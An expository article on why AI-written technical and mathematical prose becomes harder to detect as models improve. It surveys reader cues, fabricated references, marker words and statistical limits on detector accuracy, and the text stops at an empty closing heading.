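# Why AI-written technical prose gets harder to detect as it improves, and when it becomes indistinguishable

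## What it means to detect AI-written technical prose

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell from a finished text whether it was written by a person or by a language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to continue a text. Technical prose is scientific, mathematical and engineering writing, including proofs, abstracts and whole papers, and models now produce a good deal of it. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) ran a detector over papers from the preprint server arXiv. In mathematics papers from August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the ordinary paragraphs. Both shares were close to zero before 2023.

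Readers who spot such text often go by its mistakes and its padding, which suggests a simple argument that the spotting cannot last:

1. Readers now recognise AI-written technical text mainly by errors and padding.
2. Errors and padding both decline as models improve.
3. Correct, fluent text carries no other trace of its origin.
4. AI-written technical text therefore becomes indistinguishable from competent human writing.

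Each step needs its own evidence. Step 1 is about the habits of readers, and it is partly right. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, gave four senior researchers 32 anonymous one-page research proposals. The reviewers put a proposal down to AI when it listed irrelevant or nonsensical methods, cited nothing or leaned on buzzwords. They also did so when it looked "too clean", which is neither an error nor padding. And people make mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to count objective mistakes in published papers and found 3.8 per paper at the NeurIPS conference of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. (Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 suspected mistakes they reviewed, so the count is probably a little high.)

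Step 2 is a claim about models. As it applies to errors, it is hard to doubt, because models have moved so quickly from school arithmetic to open research problems.

Step 3 is the most contested. It draws a conclusion about texts from what readers notice, but a statistical detector may pick up regularities too faint or scattered for readers to see. Huang and colleagues tested this by having a strong model judge which AI-written proofs were correct. Their detectors still caught most of the proofs judged correct, at rates only a few points below those for proofs judged incorrect. The detectors flagged none of the human proofs that the same model judged incorrect. These results are strong evidence against step 3 for the models of 2026. A defender could still make the weaker claim that the remaining traces are real but shrink with each generation of models, which a test of one generation cannot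 settle.

Step 4 follows if steps 2 and 3 hold, and depends very little on step 1. The strength of step 4 depends on the meaning of "indistinguishable", which can range from fooling competent readers to a total variation distance of zero, where the human and AI distributions coincide. Researchers disagree about the future of detection. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) quote one group who think detection is achievable unless the two distributions match everywhere, though it takes more text as models improve. Another group they quote expects detection to become ever less likely as models get stronger and users more skilful. Geng and Poibeau guess that the gap will narrow but not close, and suspect that much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much people edit model output.

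### How a model writes, and where it has a choice

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. One model studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has 100,278 tokens, averaging just under five characters each. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025, *WaterMod*). The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

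A free choice is a point in a text where several wordings or notations would be equally correct. Hundreds of words could follow "She opened the door and saw", but only *b* can follow "*a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* +". Technical prose has fewer free choices than a story or an essay because the facts, the formulas and the conventions of the field determine much of the wording and notation.

Predictability is a rough measure of this. A token's surprisal is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability was one in 1,024. Text with low average surprisal is predictable. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems have considerably more bits of surprisal per character than Wikipedia pages. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, compared 500 long scientific documents with 500 historical books using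 four different models, and found the scientific documents more predictable on average. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found a similar ordering with earlier, much smaller models. NASA directives, recipes and the US legal code were easier to predict than science fiction or Shakespeare, but harder than Java code.

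Scheibner and colleagues point out that a genre may look predictable partly because the model was trained on a lot of it. Writing can also be predictable because the writer has no alternative, or because the writer has several and picks the usual one. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that Java stayed more predictable than English even after they allowed for its stricter grammar, which suggests that programmers stick to familiar forms by choice. Mathematicians probably do the same. They can open a proof with "Let ε > 0" or "Fix ε > 0", write "hence" or "so", put a formula on its own line or leave it in the sentence, and spell out a routine step or skip it, all without affecting whether the proof is valid. Forty such choices with two options each would allow about a trillion correct versions of the same proof.

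Step 3 depends on whether models make these choices as people do. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) give one reason to think they may not. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, they measure a model's "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is defined as exp(*H*/*N*), where *H* is the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the model's output and *N* is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 6 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as the roll of a fair die. Alignment tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its former value, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The main measurements were on older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. But it is plausible that a tuned model would keep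 using the same one or two phrasings where a hundred mathematicians would use several good ones.

The less freedom a genre allows, the less room there is for differences between human and AI writing to show. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a gap between human and model text of 2.15 on its measure of uncertainty for creative writing, against 1.71 for essays and 1.73 for news. The comparison did not include technical prose. Within mathematics, though, Huang and colleagues saw the expected pattern. Detection rates fell as formulas took up more of a passage, but stayed above 75% even in the most formula-heavy group.

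### Three tasks that go by one name

People use "detection" to mean at least three different tasks. The first is to classify a text as human or AI. The second is to attribute it to a particular source, such as one company's model or one named mathematician. The third is to certify that a named person wrote it, perhaps under set conditions such as no outside help. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, draws a similar division and argues that each task needs a different kind of evidence. He argues that going from "this passage resembles machine text" to "this student used AI" and then to "this student broke the rules" requires a new inference at each step, and that the resemblance alone supports only the first claim.

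One of these jobs can also succeed where another fails. If a model's proofs fall well within the range of how mathematicians write, classification fails, but comparing a given proof with the submitter's earlier papers might still show that it looks nothing like them. Even a perfect classifier could not certify that a student's solution was their own, because the student might have copied a classmate's handwritten one. Certification can use evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, supervised writing or an oral examination. The four-step argument is about classification, and extending it to attribution, or to trust in general, requires further premises.

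### Error rates and thresholds

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI. That cut-off is the decision threshold. Take 200 papers, 100 by people and 100 by a model, and a detector that scores each from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, suppose it flags 90 of the AI papers and 5 of the human ones. Its detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, is 5%. Move the threshold up to 80 and it might flag 70 AI papers and 1 human paper, for rates of 70% and 1%. The detector is the same one in both cases. (Some authors, among them Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, report the false-negative rate instead, which is the share of AI texts that slip through: 10% at the first threshold and 30% at the second.)

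A detection rate means very little without the false-positive rate. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%. Guessing produces two equal rates, so the difference between them measures how much better than guessing a detector is.

Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first. Huang and colleagues ran their own detectors on pools of about 350,000 human-written passages from 2018 to 2020 and set each threshold to flag one passage in a thousand. The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. They also tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, on text extracted from PDFs of proofs by five of the strongest models. Going by Pangram's own labels, it caught 32.4% of the proofs. When they kept its scores but set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.6%. For cost reasons, they set that threshold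 using only 3,000 human passages, so it depends on about three of them.

Detection and false-positive rates apply to human judges too. The four reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues detected 79% of the AI proposals and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI? (2026)*, a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers detected 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and mistook 36% of human ones for AI. The lecturers did better than guessing, but not reliably enough to base an accusation on their judgement.

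Evidence about a text's origin comes from three sources. The first is readers' judgement, which improves with practice, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). The second is trained detectors, which are classifiers fitted to labelled examples of human and AI text. The third is the watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider places in a model's word choices and that only the holder of a key can check. The survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2025), also covers statistical methods, some of which need no labelled examples and measure only the probability a language model assigns to a text. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, two well-known tests of this sort caught almost none of the proofs by the strongest models.

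### What counts as AI-written

Calculating any of these rates requires a correct label for every text in the test, but there is no agreed rule for assigning one. Geng and Poibeau collect conflicting definitions from the literature. One covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Another covers only coherent, grammatical and relevant model output, which excludes gibberish. Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to fix typos in their human-written proposals, so that bad spelling would not reveal that people wrote them. By the first definition, all 32 proposals in that experiment were AI text, even the human-written ones.

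Part of the difficulty is that a text's content and wording can come from different sources. *D2C-Routing* (2026) classifies the two separately, as human or AI, which gives four combinations. In mathematics, the two mixed combinations are a person writing up a proof that a model found and a model writing up a proof that a person found. A single human-or-AI score cannot distinguish these two cases. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) instead grades how the text was produced, on six levels: no AI, autocompletion, short prompts, detailed prompts, extended conversation, and a multi-step pipeline.

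Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, identify seven notions of the detection task and show that the same text can receive different labels depending on which is used. If a model wrote 40% of the words in a report, the report counts as AI-written under a 30% threshold but not under a 50% one. Labeling each sentence separately gives a mixture of labels. Another notion counts any stretch of words that already occurs in a reference collection of human writing as human, even if a model wrote it, so a stock opening like "Let ε > 0 be given" would never count as AI text.

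Huang and colleagues avoid most of this in their main test. They took papers from before ChatGPT, cut out one passage at a time and had a model write a replacement from the rest of the paper, so that each passage had a single origin. This design is right for step 3 because it isolates the traces a model leaves when it does all the wording. Papers that reach an editor often have more mixed origins, including theirs. Huang and colleagues wrote the first draft of most of the main text, had Claude models polish it, and revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese, which the models translated into English.

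## Errors and padding as evidence, and why they fade

A defect is evidence of AI authorship only if AI papers have it more often than human papers do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of AI papers with the defect by the share of human papers with it. After a reader finds the defect, the odds that the paper is AI-written are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of AI papers and 0.5% of human papers contain a fabricated reference, a citation of a work that does not exist. A fabricated reference is then 20 times as likely in an AI paper as in a human one. If one submission in five is AI-written, the odds that a given paper is AI-written start at 1 to 4. Finding a fabricated reference raises them to 20 to 4, so the probability rises from 20% to 83%. If models improve until only 0.6% of AI papers contain a fabricated reference,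 it is only 1.2 times as likely in an AI paper, and finding one raises the probability from 20% to 23%. An editor who still treated every such paper as AI-written would be wrong more than three times in four.

For this to happen, models only need to make a given mistake about as often as people do. If they made it less often, the ratio would drop below 1 and the mistake would become evidence of a human author.

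The absence of a defect is usually weak evidence of a human author. When 10% of AI papers contain a fabricated reference, 90% have clean reference lists, as do 99.5% of human papers. A clean list therefore multiplies the odds that a paper is AI-written by 0.90, which lowers the probability from 20% to 18%. When only 0.6% of AI papers contain a fabricated reference, a clean list barely changes the probability. A clean list would be good evidence of a human author only if nearly all AI papers contained fabricated references.

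### Fabricated references

Fabricated references are the easiest of these signs to count, and so far they have become more common. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to *The Lancet*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and for the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The automated check had a precision of 91% (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*), so roughly one in eleven references it flagged was probably genuine. Topaz and colleagues also name causes other than careless use of AI, such as paper mills, businesses that sell fake studies.

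Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. Some real references fail to match any database because of errors such as a garbled title, so the researchers used the pre-ChatGPT failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science and law repository. Most of the affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones. Fabricated references have also increased at computer science conferences, on a smaller scale. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17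 fabricated references at a computing-education conference in 2026, up from 3 the year before.

This looks bad for step 2, the claim that errors decline as models improve. The share of AI-assisted papers with fabricated references seems to have gone up while the models got better, so wider use of AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates from vocabulary that authors used AI in 19% of PubMed Central papers in 2023, 77% in 2025 and 89% by December 2025. If AI-assisted papers accounted for all the fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found, about 0.19% of AI-assisted papers had one in 2023, 0.28% in 2025 and 0.41% in early 2026. These rates are approximate because the two studies cover somewhat different sets of papers.

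The likely reason is that people began to use the models differently. A model that only rewords a paragraph has little opportunity to invent a source. Zhao and colleagues point out that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after researchers had started using AI to polish their prose, and they suggest that newer tools that search for literature and insert citations are responsible.

If the human rate was no higher than the overall 2023 rate of about 0.035%, the same figures imply that a fabricated reference in an early 2026 paper multiplied the odds of AI assistance by at least 11. That is fairly strong evidence, but more than 99% of AI-assisted papers did not contain a fabricated reference.

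Invented references will probably fade as a sign of AI writing, because they are easy to remove. Zhao and colleagues review experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied, so authors must already be discarding or correcting most of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues' first automatic search matched 95.1% of all references to a real work, and any author could run a similar search before submitting. It would not catch a citation of a real paper that does not support the claim.

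### False and skipped steps in proofs

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported citations of that kind in *First Proof Second Batch*, which tested four AI systems on ten research mathematics problems whose solutions nobody had published. About 30 expert referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote which. One solution attributed a theorem to a real paper by the problem's author, but the paper did not contain it, and the theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. Referees found missing or incorrect references in more than half of the solutions. Some solutions to one problem closely followed a published argument without crediting it, and even used the same labels, *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*.

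The referees also reported a recurring fault in the arguments. The solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and then pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". This pattern is probably much stronger evidence of AI authorship than a sign error or a forgotten case, which are mistakes people make all the time. A mathematician who can write out every routine lemma usually knows which step is hard and that a referee will look there first. The human solutions to the ten problems also went to a referee, and their authors revised some afterwards. Abouzaid and colleagues do not report how often human proofs have the same faults, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from their results.

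For proofs, step 2 holds up well. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes a collection of over 5,000 AI proofs, of which human graders judged 43% correct. In June 2026, on research problems, at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten. One solution took a route that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The two tests differ too much in difficulty to give a rate of improvement, and the systems in the second ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. But once a proof is correct and complete, its reader has no false step to find. (Trained detectors do not depend on errors, as Huang and colleagues showed, so the loss falls mainly on human readers.)

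### Repetition and excess length

Some of the First Proof referees complained about padding. One solution was so pedantic that they had trouble following its reasoning, and it proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove. Another was long and full of trivialities. But the referees thought that one solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one, so although AI proofs still tended to be padded in mid-2026, some were not.

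The published literature as a whole shows little sign of padding. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, compared 1.84 million engineering articles with the trends of 2015 to 2022. Abstracts published after ChatGPT's release were 4.0% shorter than the trend implied, and the number of pages per article did not differ significantly from its trend. In a sample of full texts, the body of the article was 12.9% longer than before ChatGPT, but this comparison did not adjust for trends, and articles may have been getting longer anyway. Abstracts were also less repetitive than expected, with 4.3% more distinct words per hundred. Raw model output may well be wordier, since authors and journals had edited all of these articles and many were written with little or no AI. But length and repetition are almost no help in determining who wrote a published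 paper.

Length is also the easiest defect to correct, since a user can ask for fewer words, but a shorter text can still include points that a human author would have left out. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, had four models write introductions for 76 published linguistics papers, each about as long as the original. Textbooks on academic writing describe an introduction as three moves: set out the field, find a gap in it, and present the new study. Human authors left out at least one of these moves in 28% of the papers, while the models hardly ever did. Where the human author had not stated a gap, or had not claimed that the topic was important, the models nearly always added the missing statement.

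*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports something similar for proofs. It starts from mathematicians' complaints that AI proofs dwell on trivial details, then compares which earlier results AI and human proofs cite for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones, and changing the prompt did not remove the difference. This suggests that even a short, correct proof can follow a route typical of AI.

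### Stock vocabulary

Certain words became much more common in scientific papers soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) measured this in over 14 million biomedical abstracts by comparing each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection of its 2021 and 2022 trend. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 11 times as many and "showcasing" in 10 times as many. The pandemic had also brought in many new words, but nearly all of those named things, like "remdesivir", while the excess words of 2024 were almost all matters of style.

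The excess also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI help. Kobak and colleagues first put it at about one in ten for 2024. The published version of their paper raised it to 13.5%, or about 200,000 papers a year, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

Holzwarth and colleagues later tightened the bound. Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain a word without AI, *q* the share that do contain it, and *β* the share that AI helped to write. If every AI-assisted paper contained the word, then *q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *β*. Some do not, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, which gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or 25%. To bring the minimum close to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues looked for a group of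 words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one, and so arrived at 89%. In samples of equal length, they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections, where authors have fewer free choices. The method assumes that human usage would have kept to its old trend, which gets harder to rely on each year.

Such estimates describe a whole literature, but the same words are weak evidence about a single paper. Cokyasar tracked 31 marker words that models are known or suspected to overuse, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "robust". Before ChatGPT, 33% of engineering abstracts contained at least one. Even if every AI-written abstract contained one, finding it would only triple the odds of AI authorship. A rarer word is stronger evidence but seldom appears. "Underscore" was 24 times as common as expected in 2023 to 2025,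 but was still in only about one abstract in fifty.

The words that suggest AI writing also keep changing. In Cokyasar's data, combined use of the 31 words peaked in June 2025 and had fallen by 12% by December, though the words were still almost twice as common as they would have been on the old trend. From the first half of that year to the second, "showcase" fell by 34% and "crucial" by 21%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) also found that the marker words changed from one generation of models to the next.

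"Delve" is the best-known case. Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist, surveyed 18,989 abstracts from three fields and found the word in 2.75% of those from 2024 but only 0.12% of those from part of 2026, according to TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'*. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, which has an interest in the subject, and the 2026 figure probably represents no more than two or three abstracts. But larger counts also show a decline. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "delve" in 0.3% of one large publisher's abstracts in 2024 and 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. A plausible explanation is that authors began deleting "delve" after hearing that it was seen as a sign of AI writing.

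Better models may still have favourite words. *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse of words like "delve", and mixed evidence on whether training with human feedback did. A preference for "robust" over "reliable" is not a mistake, so a developer who only wanted correct answers would have no reason to remove it.

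People can also weaken this evidence by picking up the models' habits. Suppose a word appears in 10% of AI papers and 0.5% of human ones, a ratio of 20. If human writers see the word so often that they start using it, and their rate rises to 5%, the ratio falls to 2 even though the models haven't changed. Mıhcı describes a further loop in which a journal publishes AI-drafted text under a person's name, and developers may later use it as an example of human writing for new detectors and models.

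How far this has gone is uncertain. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have begun to copy the models in speech, but they expect changes in human vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. The Korean abstracts support this view. Those with more of the new style words had fewer of the plain expressions those words replaced, which fits a model rewording the whole abstract better than it fits authors picking up a word here and there.

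### What readers go by

The strongest evidence that people can recognise AI text comes from general non-fiction. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 magazine and newspaper articles and had models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Four readers who did not use AI for writing were close to guessing on the first 60 articles, detecting 57% of the AI articles and mistaking about 52% of the human ones for AI. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

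The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar in 25%. They took grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer, and factual accuracy did not seem to matter much to them. When Russell and colleagues told a model to avoid the cues that these readers had listed, the majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that round, although one of the five readers did not catch a single AI article. When the readers mistook a human article for AI, it was often because the author had used a word like "crucial". Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers, and the models they tested date from 2024.

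Experts judging scientific text have done less well. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists a test in which eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI abstracts from human ones. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the four physicists and astronomers had individual accuracies ranging from 59% to 88%. They gave the human and AI proposals almost the same marks for quality, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5, so overall quality could not have helped them much in identifying the author. Besides nonsensical methods and the other cues mentioned earlier, they took a template-like structure and round-number timelines as signs of AI, and insider jargon like "blobs" as a sign of a human. They used these cues inconsistently and sometimes disagreed about whether a feature suggested AI or a human. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans".

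These results weaken step 1. Errors were one of several cues for the physicists and barely a cue for Russell and colleagues' readers, so either group might still detect text from better models.

Sadallah and colleagues gave a student from outside the project a guide to the three moves and a summary of how models tend to use them. The student then judged 120 linguistics introductions one at a time, half of them by Claude Opus 4.8, and got 90% right. The student cited the structure of the argument in 118 judgements and the writing style in only 15. This structural cue had nothing to do with errors, and better instructions to the model made it stronger. The student caught all 30 of the AI introductions written with a prompt that explained how introductions work, but only 24 of the 30 written without that explanation. This was a single, well-briefed reader, and the result may not carry over to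 other fields.

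## How closely AI and human text must match before detection fails

An AI-written proof without errors or padding can still differ from a human's, for example in the order of its steps or in how often it uses "hence" rather than "so". Such differences are easier to detect when they are larger or when the detector has more text. For a given size of difference and amount of text, statistical theory limits how accurately any detector, including a human reader, can tell AI text from human text.

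### The best that any detector can do

Suppose that where either "hence" or "so" would fit, mathematicians write "hence" 50% of the time and a model writes it 70% of the time. A detector that uses only this word does best by guessing AI for "hence" and human for "so". It then misclassifies 50% of the human cases and 30% of the AI cases, for an average error of 40%, which is slightly better than the 50% error of a coin toss.

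Total variation distance (TV) measures the gap between the two sources. For each possible text, we take the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the model does. TV is half the sum of these differences. In the example, the differences are 0.2 for "hence" and 0.2 for "so", which gives a TV of 0.2. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they could never produce the same text.

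Schnell derives the smallest average error of any detector from this number. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that a person writes the text *x* and *Q*(*x*) for the probability that the model does, and suppose that half of all texts are AI-written. (In practice the share is rarely a half, which matters a great deal for a verdict on one paper.)

1. The best detector knows both probabilities and picks the source with the higher one. It errs when *x* came from the other source, which adds ½ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)) to the average error.
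2. Summed over all texts, the error is half the overlap between the two sources, ½ Σ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)).
3. The smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* equals ½(*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|). Each source's probabilities add up to 1, so the overlap is 1 − ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, which is 1 − TV.
4. The smallest average error is therefore (1 − TV)/2.

For a TV of 0.2 this gives 40%, as before. Better software can bring a detector closer to this limit but never past it. A detector could avoid all mistakes only if the TV were 1, meaning no person could write any text the model might write.

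TV also limits how far a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate. For any set of texts, the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does can differ by at most the TV, and the texts a detector flags are one such set. If the TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can flag at most 11% of AI texts.

Researchers often sum up a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

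AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the ROC curve, which sits in a square with sides of length 1. The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, so the curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs with slope 1 until it reaches height 1. The region above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which simplifies to the same expression.

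| TV | Smallest average error | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last two columns are upper bounds, which even the best detector for a given pair of sources may not reach. In the "hence" example, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.68, but the best detector reaches only 0.60. A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at a strict threshold. With a TV of 0.5, a detector might have an AUROC close to 0.875 and still miss about half of the AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

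### What more text adds

Those limits apply to whatever unit of text the detector is given, and TV is usually larger for longer texts. Suppose a text contains many free choices, each between a different pair of words, and the model picks one word of each pair 70% of the time while people pick it 50% of the time. If the choices are independent, the TV is 0.2 for one choice, 0.48 for ten, 0.81 for forty and about 0.95 for ninety. The smallest average error falls from 40% for one choice to 26%, 10% and roughly 2% for the longer texts.

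Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) used this effect in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. They proved that if the TV for one sample is above zero, however small, enough independent samples from the same source will bring the best detector's AUROC arbitrarily close to 1. They estimate that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the text required. Their example is a social media account with hundreds of posts, where a detector can pool the evidence.

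The two theorems are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues fix the amount of text and let the distance between AI and human writing shrink, while Chakraborty and colleagues fix the distance and let the amount of text grow. Any nonzero distance can be detected with enough text, but the amount needed grows without limit as the distance shrinks. An editor with one paper cannot ask for a longer one, so detection depends on whether the distance is large enough to show up in a text of that length.

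A formula in Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, makes it possible to work this out. If a detector averages a score over *n* pieces of evidence, it needs

*n* = (1/*ρ*) × ((*z*₀*σ*₀ + *z*₁*σ*₁) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀))².

Here *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the average scores of human and AI text, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ measure how much the scores vary within each group. The values of *z*₀ and *z*₁ come from the bell curve and depend on the error rates required. For 1% false positives *z*₀ is 2.33, and for 95% detection *z*₁ is 1.64. The factor *ρ* is 1 if the pieces of evidence are independent and smaller if they are not.

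For the word choices, a person picks the model's favourite option with an average frequency of 0.5 and the model picks it with an average frequency of 0.7, so the formula gives about 92 choices. Over 92 choices, a person picks that option 46 times on average and the model picks it 64 times. Both counts vary by four or five from text to text, so a threshold at about 57 separates nearly all the texts.

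Suppose a newer model uses its most frequent option only 55% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the formula gives about 1,570 choices. At 51%, it gives roughly 39,000. Every wording in these examples is correct, so a reader couldn't tell the two models from each other or from people by looking for mistakes.

To apply this to real documents, suppose technical prose has one independent free choice for every ten words. At that rate, which is invented, a 100-word paragraph would have 10 choices, a 400-word proof 40, and an 8,000-word paper 800. The table gives the detection rates at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

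| Text | Independent choices | Model takes its favourite 70% of the time | Model takes its favourite 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 10 | 15% | 2% |
| Proof | 40 | 58% | 4% |
| Whole paper | 800 | nearly 100% | 69% |

So the same model's writing can be close to undetectable in a single proof and easy to detect in a paper. A claim that AI text has become undetectable should therefore state the length of text it applies to.

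The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that parts of a text are independent. A writer who spells "behaviour" with a *u* forty times has made only one choice, and someone who likes short sentences will write them throughout. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem allows sentences on the same topic to depend on one another, though the topics remain independent, and it requires more text. In Janga and Zhan's formula, a *ρ* of one half doubles the required length. Schnell adds that a longer text can never make the best detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero unless the differences keep accumulating. If a model's habits showed only in the opening paragraph, for example, the other twenty pages would add no evidence.

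Real detectors do improve as passages get longer. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, on encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 10.5% of AI passages of 10 tokens and 59% of those of 200 tokens, the longest they tested. For a simpler detector based on the average probability of each token, they extrapolate that 80% detection would take about 1,100 tokens. Both methods work without labelled examples, and the AI passages came from two small open models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a trained detector could identify an AI-written proof.

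Chakraborty and colleagues report a much steeper improvement. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. The training data also changed between the two tests, which may account for the rest of the gain.

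The 1/TV² rule also needs a correction. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that the number of samples needed depends instead on the Hellinger distance, which gives more weight to texts that only one of the sources is likely to produce. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the basic rule that this number is roughly one divided by the squared Hellinger distance.

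A rare but unmistakable habit can take far fewer samples to detect than a slight general preference, even when the total variation distance (TV) per sample is the same. Suppose one model takes its favourite option 60% of the time where people take it 50% of the time, and another writes exactly as people do, except that one in ten of its proofs contains a phrase no person would use. The TV is 0.1 in both cases, per choice for the first model and per proof for the second. Detecting the first 95% of the time with 1% false positives takes about 390 choices. Detecting the second 95% of the time takes only 29 proofs, with no false positives.

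### Better text is not always more human

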